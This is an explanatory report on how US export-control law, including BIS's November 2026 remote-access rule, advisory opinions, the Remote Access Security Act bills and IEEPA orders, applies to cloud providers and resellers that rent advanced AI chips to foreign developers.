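# Regulating cloud providers and foreign resellers of computing power for frontier AI training

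## How rented computing power reaches a foreign AI developer

Developers of large AI models mainly use specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres that hold thousands of them. A developer can buy these chips or rent time on them over a network from a company that owns them, known as a cloud compute provider. The market crosses borders easily. A provider with its head office in the United States may rent chips in Malaysia to a customer in Beijing.

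The United States requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. That requirement developed from laws about shipping goods, and for years it did not apply to much of the rental market. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, brought into force a rule on remote access on 19 November 2026. Bills on the same subject are before Congress.

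### From the chip designer to the user of the model

Suppose a company in Malaysia wants to rent out a cluster of 16,000 H100s, a GPU released in 2022. The American company Nvidia designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan fabricates it. A server maker mounts eight GPUs in each server together with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, so the cluster needs 2,000 servers. A data-centre owner provides the building, the cooling and roughly 20 megawatts of electricity. A cloud operator installs the servers, connects them and runs the software that assigns machines to customers. The owner and the operator are often the same company.

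The operator may sell computing capacity directly to an AI developer, or sell a block of it to a reseller, which divides it and sells it under its own name. The developer trains a model on the machines, and another firm may then build that model into a product without handling any servers itself.

| Party | What it owns | What it controls | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The design, and the chips until sale | Its choice of buyers; later software updates | Its direct buyers, and not always the final site |
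| Server maker | The servers until sale | Its choice of buyers and delivery addresses | The buyer and the delivery address |
| Data-centre owner | Building, power supply, cooling | Physical access | Power draw, and which tenant has which racks |
| Cloud operator | Usually the servers, though it may lease them | Which account gets which machines, and for how long | Account details, payments, hours of use, network traffic |
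| Reseller | A contract for capacity, often no hardware | Its choice of customers | Its own customers' names and bills |
| Customer | Its data, its code and the model it trains | The software on the rented machines | Everything it runs |
| User of the model | At most a copy of the model | The product built on it | The model's answers |

Contracts divide these roles differently, but the division causes problems under most arrangements. The operator can measure how much its machines are used but may know only the reseller's name, while the reseller knows the customer but may be unable to monitor the machines. Neither can easily tell what the customer is computing if the customer controls the software.

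Real sites can be harder to sort into roles than those in the table. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast on export controls, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the RAND research institute, described a site near Singapore where YTL Power had announced one project with Nvidia and another with GDS, a data-centre company he called Chinese. He said the two facilities were across the street from each other. Both men spoke from industry knowledge and provided no documents, so their remarks are better evidence of how close the parties are than of who used which chips.

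### What the customer rents

Regulators and legislators usually take their terms for cloud services from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes a cloud as a shared pool of computing resources that customers can use over a network, quickly and with little help from the provider's staff. It divides cloud services into three models according to how much of the underlying system the customer controls.

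Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including its own operating system. An AI developer that rents a few thousand GPUs as bare machines and installs its own training code is buying IaaS. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the customer controls its own applications, but the provider manages the operating system and supplies the tools. A developer might upload its data and a description of its model to a managed training service, which finds the machines and runs the job. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses an application that the provider runs, such as a chatbot in a web browser or a finished model that other companies' programs query over the internet.

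IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, points out that a company that rents bare machines to train a model could train it on a managed platform instead. Both services can run the same work on the same chips, so a law that names only one of them leaves customers free to buy the other.

"The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing", which Mell and Grance wrote for buyers and planners in 2011, lists "essential characteristics" of cloud services, some of which describe a large AI lease poorly. It describes customers who obtain capacity automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff, and release it as demand falls. A developer that wants 16,000 linked GPUs normally negotiates a contract and keeps the machines for months. This is closer to the paper's "private cloud", in which one organisation has exclusive use of infrastructure that a third party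 may own and operate. Two other characteristics matter for regulation. Cloud systems meter use, so the provider has a record of how much each account consumed. Customers generally do not know exactly where their work runs, although they may be able to choose a country or a data centre.

Unlike a cloud provider, a colocation company rents out only floor space, power, cooling and a network connection, and the tenant brings its own servers. The tenant owns the chips, decides who may use them and can take them away when the lease ends. The difference matters for export control because someone has to ship the chips to a colocation tenant, as an ordinary delivery of goods to a known buyer, while a cloud customer receives no chips. The tenant may itself be a cloud operator, which puts the colocation company one step further from the people who use the machines.

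### Training a model and running it

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights. The developer feeds in a batch of text or other data, and the chips calculate how far off the model's predictions were and how to change each weight to reduce the error. The chips then apply the changes and move on to the next batch, repeating the process many thousands of times.

Developers need thousands of chips because training a frontier model takes so many operations. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 40% of that is a reasonable figure for a long run, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years, while the Malaysian cluster of 16,000 would need about ten weeks.

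Memory is the second reason. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so eleven chips could barely store the weights. Training also requires space for the corrections to the weights and for running averages of past corrections, which together take several times as much space as the weights. The developer therefore has to spread one model over many chips, give different chips different batches of data, and have them exchange results at every step. One slow link delays thousands of chips, so a developer wants a cluster with very fast internal connections, and 16,000 GPUs scattered among unconnected sites are a poor substitute.

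Inference means running a finished model. The weights stay fixed while the model answers requests, and each request is largely independent of the next. With some compression, a model the size of Llama 3.1 fits on one eight-GPU server. The operator can place copies in many locations and add more as demand grows. A popular service may use as many chips in total as a training run, but it has less need for them to be in one tightly connected block.

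A provider might hope to tell the two apart from the outside: training as one large reservation under steady load, inference as many small jobs that rise and fall with the working day. The pattern is a clue and not much more. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model produces large numbers of attempted answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights accordingly. Much of that work is inference. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, gives as its concern computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models, so the distinction does not settle which rentals worry the government. (The rule says "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older documents say "artificial intelligence"; Executive Order 14434 made the change.)

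### How US export control works

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the Act lets the President control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, meaning commodities, software and technology. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It treats all US-origin items as subject to the regulations "wherever located", along with foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content.

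BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as an actual shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. If the server maker sends its 2,000 servers from Texas to Malaysia, it exports them. If the Malaysian company later moves some to Indonesia, it reexports them, and if it sells some to another company in Malaysia, it makes an in-country transfer.

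The definitions of export and reexport cover some cases in which nobody ships anything. A company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But this rule concerns technical information and does not mention the use of a machine.

Most trade needs no licence. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may proceed without one unless the regulations require it. To find out whether an item needs a licence, an exporter starts with its export control classification number (ECCN), which identifies its entry on the Commerce Control List. The most relevant entries here are ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the chip entry and added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine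 other entries. These paragraphs cover products that the list classifies by another feature, such as a server with strong encryption, but that also reach the performance levels in 3A090 or 4A090.

Next the exporter checks the destination. It compares the reasons for control in the ECCN with BIS's country chart, where an X means that a licence is necessary. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* bases the group on the State Department's list. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS names Macau separately in the chip rules. Under those rules, the location of a firm's ultimate parent matters as well as the delivery address, so a firm in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips much as a firm in Shanghai does.

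Even if the chart shows no X, the exporter still has to consider who will use the item and for what. A licence requirement that depends on the item's purpose is called an end-use control. It usually applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden purpose, which the regulations define broadly. The definition, which NYU Compliance & Enforcement traces to 1996, includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS infers this awareness when an exporter consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning facts, so a server maker cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking who a new Malaysian company's customers are.

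A BIS licence authorises a specific transaction, while a License Exception is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. BIS may review a licence application on its merits or with a presumption of denial, and that choice can determine whether any trade happens. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed this policy for China and Macau but kept the licence requirement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials now review applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial.

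### Measuring a chip

The line in that policy, like most lines in the chip rules, relies on total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

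An H100 working on 8-bit numbers peaks at about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or 1,979 trillion operations. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a score of 15,832, the figure that the National Law Review (2026) lists for the chip. With 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles, so the score hardly changes. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't look twice as powerful when its maker quotes a speed for shorter numbers. BIS's measure excludes the rate, twice as high, that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros in a regular pattern. The H100's score is more than three times the main threshold in 3A090, which is 4,800.

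Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. One eight-GPU server has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and the cluster in Malaysia has about 253 million. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer B200s has 2,592,000, according to the National Law Review's figures, so about 98 such racks would match the cluster.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only peak arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although it has more and faster memory and runs large models better. Perhaps for that reason, the January 2026 policy limits memory bandwidth (to 6,500 gigabytes a second) as well as TPP (to 21,000). TPP is also a rate, so a customer that rents a cluster for a day has access to the same TPP as one that rents it for a year.

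### A service in which no chip changes hands

Before November 2026, a server maker could generally ship H100s to the Malaysian operator without a licence, because Malaysia is not in Country Group D:5 and the operator has no Chinese parent. Some months later, a developer in Beijing could sign a contract, upload its data, train a model on 16,000 of those chips for ten weeks and download the weights. The chips would stay in Malaysia throughout, though the developer would have needed a licence to buy even one of them.

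Freshfields wrote in July 2026 that the EAR did not usually control remote access unless the access involved exporting a controlled item. Operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built a business on this, selling remote access as "GPU as a service". The National Law Review links this business to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of advanced American chips, but adds that some of the chips were probably shipped on to China. Import figures alone cannot distinguish those chips from the ones used for rentals. BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. That reading surprised many companies and raises the question of what the statute allows.

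Any control that works through shipments is hard to apply to rented computing power, because the seller has to decide whether it needs a licence when the servers ship, and the operator may not have signed its customers by then. Once a customer logs in, the seller has been paid and can no longer withhold the servers. The November rule is meant to address this by having exporters report what they know about a data centre's present and future customers, and by requiring a new authorisation if an operator later puts its chips to a restricted use.

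## Establishing the legal authority to regulate remote access

ECRA's controls on items apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and renting out time on a chip is none of these in the ordinary sense. To restrict rentals, the US government can argue that the hardware behind the service remains under control, ask Congress to add remote access to the statute, or use the President's emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. It has tried all three since 2021. BIS's past advice makes the hardware argument harder to sustain.

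### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the export regulations applied to grid and cloud computing. Customers would store data or run programs on the provider's machines, and the provider could not see which applications they ran. BIS (2009) replied that the service fell outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer receives the results of a calculation, and the machine stays where it is. Sending the customer controlled software or a non-public manual would be an export, but only of the software or manual.

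BIS concluded that a provider is not normally the exporter of data that a customer takes out of the cloud, because the customer gets the main benefit. It also concluded that a provider has no duty to ask about its customers' nationality.

The letter left more room for regulation than its best-known sentence suggests. Section 744.6 of the regulations forbids Americans to perform services that they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and BIS told the company that cloud computing could fall under that section. BIS also considered computers exported under License Exception APP, a standing permission to export on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use the machines, even over a network. A cloud provider that received such a computer would still have to meet that condition, although its service was not itself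 subject to the regulations. BIS excused only those providers whose customers drew on many machines at once, so that nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. That reasoning does not apply to a developer that reserves 16,000 identified GPUs for ten weeks. BIS therefore accepted in 2009 that it could restrict remote use as a condition of exporting hardware, even though it did not treat the service itself as subject to the regulations. The November 2026 rule depends on the same distinction between hardware and service.

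The later opinions decided less about computing capacity. The 2011 opinion concerned whether access to customers' data by a provider's foreign IT staff amounted to a deemed export. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the two opinions issued by then covered few scenarios and put the burden of compliance on cloud users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who run an application on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, so foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption products this way without a licence. It acknowledged that technology might still be exported.

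Industry lawyers welcomed the result. DeButts (2014) wrote that the third opinion completed the guidance on how providers could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. The reasoning also had critics. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the logic of the 2009 opinion "a bit at odds" with normal export-control concepts, and Burns (2014), in *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, called the problem of when cloud software leaves the country a "tricky metaphysical question".

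BIS writes an advisory opinion for one company, based on the facts that company supplies, and warned in its 2009 letter that different facts may bring different obligations. It can therefore depart from the letter without amending a regulation. But the industry has based its compliance systems on this advice for nearly two decades, which matters when BIS seeks to penalise past conduct.

The government also departed from the 2014 reasoning, at least briefly, in its treatment of hosted AI models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government imposed export controls that month that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, even though people who use a hosted model normally download no software. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded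 the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

### Chips "for an entity" headquartered in China

BIS published its second round of chip controls in October 2023. One provision, § 744.23(a)(3), requires a licence to send advanced chips and servers even to otherwise unrestricted countries if the items are "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Its obvious targets were the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

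"For" covers more than "to". If a Malaysian company buys servers as the agent of a Beijing firm, the shipment goes to the Malaysian company but is for the Beijing firm. It is less clear whether "for" applies if the Malaysian company buys the servers on its own account, keeps them and rents out time on them. The National Law Review points out that the provision did not expressly include the delivery of computing power as a service.

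The rest of the 2023 document suggests that BIS thought it still had to address rentals. BIS expressed concern that China might use infrastructure as a service to undermine the chip controls. It asked providers how feasible they would find additional regulation and how they could recognise a customer who was developing a powerful AI model. If BIS believed that it already required a licence for the largest rentals, it would probably have told providers in this document.

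### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

The Biden administration took a broader approach in its last week. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, approved data-centre operators and small orders. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The government would have decided how many chips each country received, and so limited how much capacity anyone there could rent out.

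The rule also added model weights to the control list, under a new entry numbered 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and a companion provision extended it to weights that foreign companies produced with controlled American technology. This allowed regulators to regulate a rental indirectly, by controlling the weights it produced. If a Beijing developer trained a model in Malaysia and downloaded the weights, it would be sending a controlled item across a border, and regulators would not have to argue that the rental itself was an export. However, a training run the size of Llama 3.1's, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, fell well below the threshold. A developer could also avoid the control by leaving its weights in Malaysia and running the model there.

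Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and US allies, and reports that companies were then unsure which parts remained valid, because some parts had restated older guidance. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. BIS confirms that it never enforced the rule, so neither theory, the worldwide licence or the control on weights, was tested.

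On the day of the announcement, BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An operator that already had the chips could make an in-country transfer by starting to use them for such training. Americans who supported the training might also need a licence.

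The statement contained the main legal mechanism of the 2026 rule, but applied it only to weapons and military-intelligence uses. It did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot, unless the exporter knew of a forbidden use. At the same time, BIS published a list of warning signs, which according to the National Law Review directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. Nothing in this material stated that large commercial rentals already required a licence.

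### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would settle the matter by amending ECRA to add remote access to the events that BIS can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed the current version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

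Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items. The law firm wrote in January 2026 that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The bill mainly grants power, so BIS would still have to write a regulation. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House text would let the Commerce Department require a licence if it found that use of the equipment might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

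Senators David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, two from each party, sponsor a different bill, S. 3519. It would amend ECRA's definitions, its statement of policy and its sections on the powers of the President and the Commerce Secretary. According to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket, the Secretary would also have to keep Congress informed before issuing regulations under the amended Act. The bill was introduced on 17 December 2025 and referred to the Senate Banking Committee (FastDemocracy, *S 3519*, 2025). The House and Senate bills differ in which services they cover.

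Neither version had become law by 4 December 2026, and the most likely route to passage that month was the annual defence bill. Maggie Eastland reported in the Business Standard that Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, had cleared three chip bills for inclusion: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. RASA was not among them, but she also reported that the AI Overwatch Act included provisions, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

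Those provisions could be much weaker than RASA or nearly as strong. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as introduced in the House, adds a section to ECRA on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips to countries of concern. In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) described a Senate version that would require the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing less advanced chips, that the exports would not facilitate remote access by unauthorised parties. That condition applies only to licensing shipments and gives BIS no power over rentals of chips already abroad. If the December text goes further and makes remote access subject to BIS licensing, it will serve the same purpose as RASA.

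Negotiators expected to release the package within days. Any of these bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that Democrats take control of both chambers that month, which gives Republican leaders a reason to settle their terms in the defence bill.

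### How the November rule proceeds without an amendment

BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It reasons that advanced chips and the servers that contain them are items under ECRA, so it can place an end-use control on them. The new § 744.24 requires a licence for one end use, which is operation in a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. A server maker that knows of this use when it ships the servers must apply for a licence.

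BIS regulates chips that have already arrived by treating a change in their use as an in-country transfer. An operator that switches its chips from a permitted use to the restricted one needs a licence, even if it took no part in importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the rule "breaks new regulatory ground" by moving from the shipment of hardware to the supply of computing power.

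The text of ECRA gives BIS considerable support for regulating remote access. The Act contains the definition of an in-country transfer that the regulations use, and a change of end use or end user meets it, so an item can be transferred without moving or changing owner. The Act also covers transfers by foreign persons and directs the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of end uses that threaten national security. If the operator in Malaysia takes its 16,000 H100s off weather forecasting for a local agency and assigns them to a Beijing developer that trains language models, it is natural to say that the use of the chips has changed.

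If the same chips train language models first for a company in Kuala Lumpur and then for one in Beijing, the work is identical and only the customer differs. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. The Beijing developer does not qualify because it never receives the chips it uses. To distinguish the two cases, BIS has to argue that the location of the customer's headquarters is part of the end use, which makes a control on an item work very much like a control on a service.

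WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) bases its objection on that resemblance. The firm says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under ECRA because it regulates a service that non-US companies provide. The firm argues that the rule makes a significant exception to the 2009 advice if it requires a licence for supplying computing capacity "as such". ECRA's structure partly supports the objection. The Act lets the President control items, but it covers activities only when US persons carry them out, and only in connection with subjects such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services. A court could infer from these limits that Congress meant to leave other services alone.

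BIS can reply that its rule does not forbid any service. The Malaysian operator may rent the Beijing developer any amount of capacity on chips that the United States does not control. It needs a licence only if the capacity is on controlled American hardware, and the 2009 opinion recognised conditions on the remote use of exported hardware. This reply seems strong for a new shipment to a data centre whose customers the exporter knows about, because the licence attaches to an ordinary export. It is weaker when an existing site changes customers.

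WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported RASA, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. That is awkward for BIS, though not decisive, since agencies often ask Congress for clear authority even when they already have a plausible argument for it. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

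The theory fits worst where nothing has changed, such as when an operator has served the same Chinese customer on the same chips since 2024, with no new shipment or use. Under the rule, such operators must still obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that this licence would lift. BIS may not need such a prohibition in practice, because it can use its ordinary power over exports to refuse the operator its next order of chips.

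Because the rule relies on exports and transfers, it also leaves out data centres inside the United States. Chips in a Texas data centre have not been exported, and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. The National Law Review concludes that the rule, by its terms, does not cover capacity rented from an American site. A Beijing developer could therefore face a licence requirement in Malaysia but none under this rule in Texas. This difference follows from the rule's legal basis but is hard to reconcile with its purpose.

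Challengers will struggle to bring these arguments to court. ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirements, which is why the rule could take effect while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. The exemption also removes the usual form of judicial review. A company could still raise constitutional claims, argue that BIS has plainly exceeded the statute, or wait for a penalty and contest it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. That helps challengers who get a hearing, but few companies will want to risk a penalty or their supply of chips to get that far.

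### The claim about rentals since 2023

In addition to introducing the new control, BIS maintains in the preamble to the November rule that § 744.23(a)(3) "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments in which the Chinese company is the recipient or end user (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS reads "for an entity" to include exports on behalf of that entity, for example when the entity bought the hardware, directly or through others, or when it used the data centre remotely and took all or more than half of the computing power. BIS adds that companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

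The old control, read this way, covers different rentals from the new one:

| Rental to a Beijing developer | § 744.23(a)(3) as BIS reads it | The new § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 of the 16,000 H100s in Malaysia | Covered, at 56% of the site | Covered, at about 142 million TPP |
| 7,000 of the 16,000 | Not covered by the 50% example, at 44% | Covered, at about 111 million TPP |
| All 400 H100s at a small site | Covered, at 100% | Not covered, at about 6.3 million TPP |

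The passage does not give a period over which to measure the share, so a customer that takes 80% of a site for three months and nothing for the rest of the year might or might not qualify. If a server maker shipped to an operator that had no customers yet, it is also hard to say that the export was "for" a Chinese developer that signed a contract the next year. BIS would have to find a later in-country transfer. The reading is strongest where a Chinese company had reserved the whole site before the hardware left the factory.

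The reading has some appeal in that kind of case. A company that commissions a data centre, takes all its capacity for the life of the chips and pays enough to cover their cost has most of what an owner has. If § 744.23(a)(3) could not apply to such an arrangement, a Chinese company could avoid it by having someone else hold title to the servers. This justifies treating some leases as disguised purchases, but it does not explain why a customer with 51% of a site's capacity for a month should count, and the 50% figure does not appear in the phrase BIS is interpreting.

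Lawyers object mainly to the lack of notice. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The National Law Review treats the position as a retroactive ban, because companies in China had understood that they could rent the chips they could not buy. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise states that Chinese companies could rent capacity from data centres abroad before the rule. These accounts show that specialist lawyers did not read the 2023 provision as BIS now does, though they do not prove that the rentals were lawful.

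They have good grounds. The 2009 opinion was available throughout, the 2023 document included questions about future regulation of cloud providers, and the 2025 policy statement covered only weapons and military intelligence. BIS's support for RASA also supports their case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court defers to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous, and not where a new reading would unfairly surprise the people it binds. Due process separately requires fair notice before the government imposes a penalty. On the available evidence, a penalty for an ordinary majority rental in 2024 looks considerably more vulnerable to challenge than a licence requirement for a new shipment in 2027.

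Even if BIS never brings a case, its claim can affect companies. The export regulations forbid anyone to sell, finance, service or use an item with knowledge that it was exported unlawfully. If BIS is right about 2023, a bank that refinances an affected data centre, or a contractor that repairs its servers, may be dealing in unlawfully exported goods. An operator that discloses its rentals draws attention to business it believed was legal, while one that does not has to explain to lenders and suppliers why it disagrees with BIS. Holland & Knight advises companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries.

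### Emergency powers

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), so it does not depend on the definition of an export. Under IEEPA, a President who has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad can regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A contract between an American cloud company and a foreign customer fits that description fairly easily, whether or not an item crosses a border.

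The order relies on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. It directs the Commerce Department to make US providers of infrastructure as a service verify the identity of foreign account holders, and it allows restrictions on accounts linked to particular foreign persons or places. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models and added requirements for foreign resellers. The 2024 proposal would implement both orders through a single regulation.

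On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which called for the AI-training reports, but he left in place Order 13984, which supports the identity checks. To revive the reports, the Commerce Department would need a new order or would have to argue that Order 13984 alone is broad enough to cover them. That argument is harder to make for AI training in general than for training that might assist cyberattacks, because the declared emergency concerns cyber activity.

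IEEPA also has limits. The President must renew an emergency every year. The Act also exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A cloud provider might argue that the exemption covers data and model weights, although renting out computing time is less like publishing than running a video service is. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. That decision is less of a threat to Order 13984, because requiring a provider to identify a customer, or banning it from serving one, is much closer to the Act's express power to regulate and prohibit transactions than a tariff is.

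Order 13984 and the November rule also reach different companies, because one follows the nationality of the provider and the other follows the American chip:

| Where a Beijing developer rents 16,000 H100s | November rule | Order 13984 | RASA, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company's site in Malaysia | Requires a licence | Applies only if the company resells a US provider's service | BIS could require a licence |
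| A US company's site in Malaysia | Requires a licence | Supports identity checks, if the provider is the US company itself and not a foreign subsidiary | BIS could require a licence |
| A US company's site in Texas | Does not apply | Supports identity checks | BIS could probably require a licence |

A President could issue a broader emergency order under IEEPA. Presidents used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, while the older export statute had lapsed, which sets a precedent for using it to control American goods in foreign hands. An order on remote access could cover both American sites and foreign operators that use American chips. It would take effect sooner than a bill, but the next President could revoke it in a day, as happened to Executive Order 14110.

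## Defining the cloud provider: processing, storage and model hosting

A regulator who wants to control rented computing power first has to decide which services and businesses to cover. A rule that names one type of service may let a provider sell the same chips as another type, while a rule that covers any use of a computer over a network takes in a large part of the software industry. Five American texts from 2024 to 2026 set the scope quite differently. Only the November 2026 rule is in force, and it largely avoids the problem by regulating the chips and leaving the service undefined.

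### The wording of the five texts

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), which covers customer identification, defines an "IaaS product" as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the consumer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A US provider is "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product". The main duties fall on US providers of US products, which are products that are owned by a US person or operated on US territory.

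The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an AI review office in the U.S. Commerce Department and required cloud providers and chip sellers to check their customers. It lapsed when the last Congress ended. The bill uses nearly the same product wording, but adds "cloud-based" before "processing". It defines the provider as a person who "sells or makes otherwise available to customers" such a product, and does not limit "person" by nationality.

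The House version of the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (RASA, 2026) defines remote access but not a provider or a service. Remote access means access by a foreign person to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The person must be in a different location from the item, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The access must also be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. Since a customer is unlikely to rent a cluster by accident, this condition makes more sense for a provider that fails to notice who is logging in.

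The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is narrower on almost every point. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only access from outside the United States by a "foreign person of concern", one tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The access must be "through a cloud infrastructure service", which the bill equates with the standards agency NIST's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Secretary must determine that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, a higher bar than the House's "could pose".

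The two bills also differ on whom BIS could regulate. The Senate bill lets the President regulate "the provision of remote access", so the provider would normally need the licence, although the penalty clauses also cover customers. The House bill lets him regulate the remote access itself and mentions its provision only in some clauses, so BIS could probably place the duty on either the provider or the customer.

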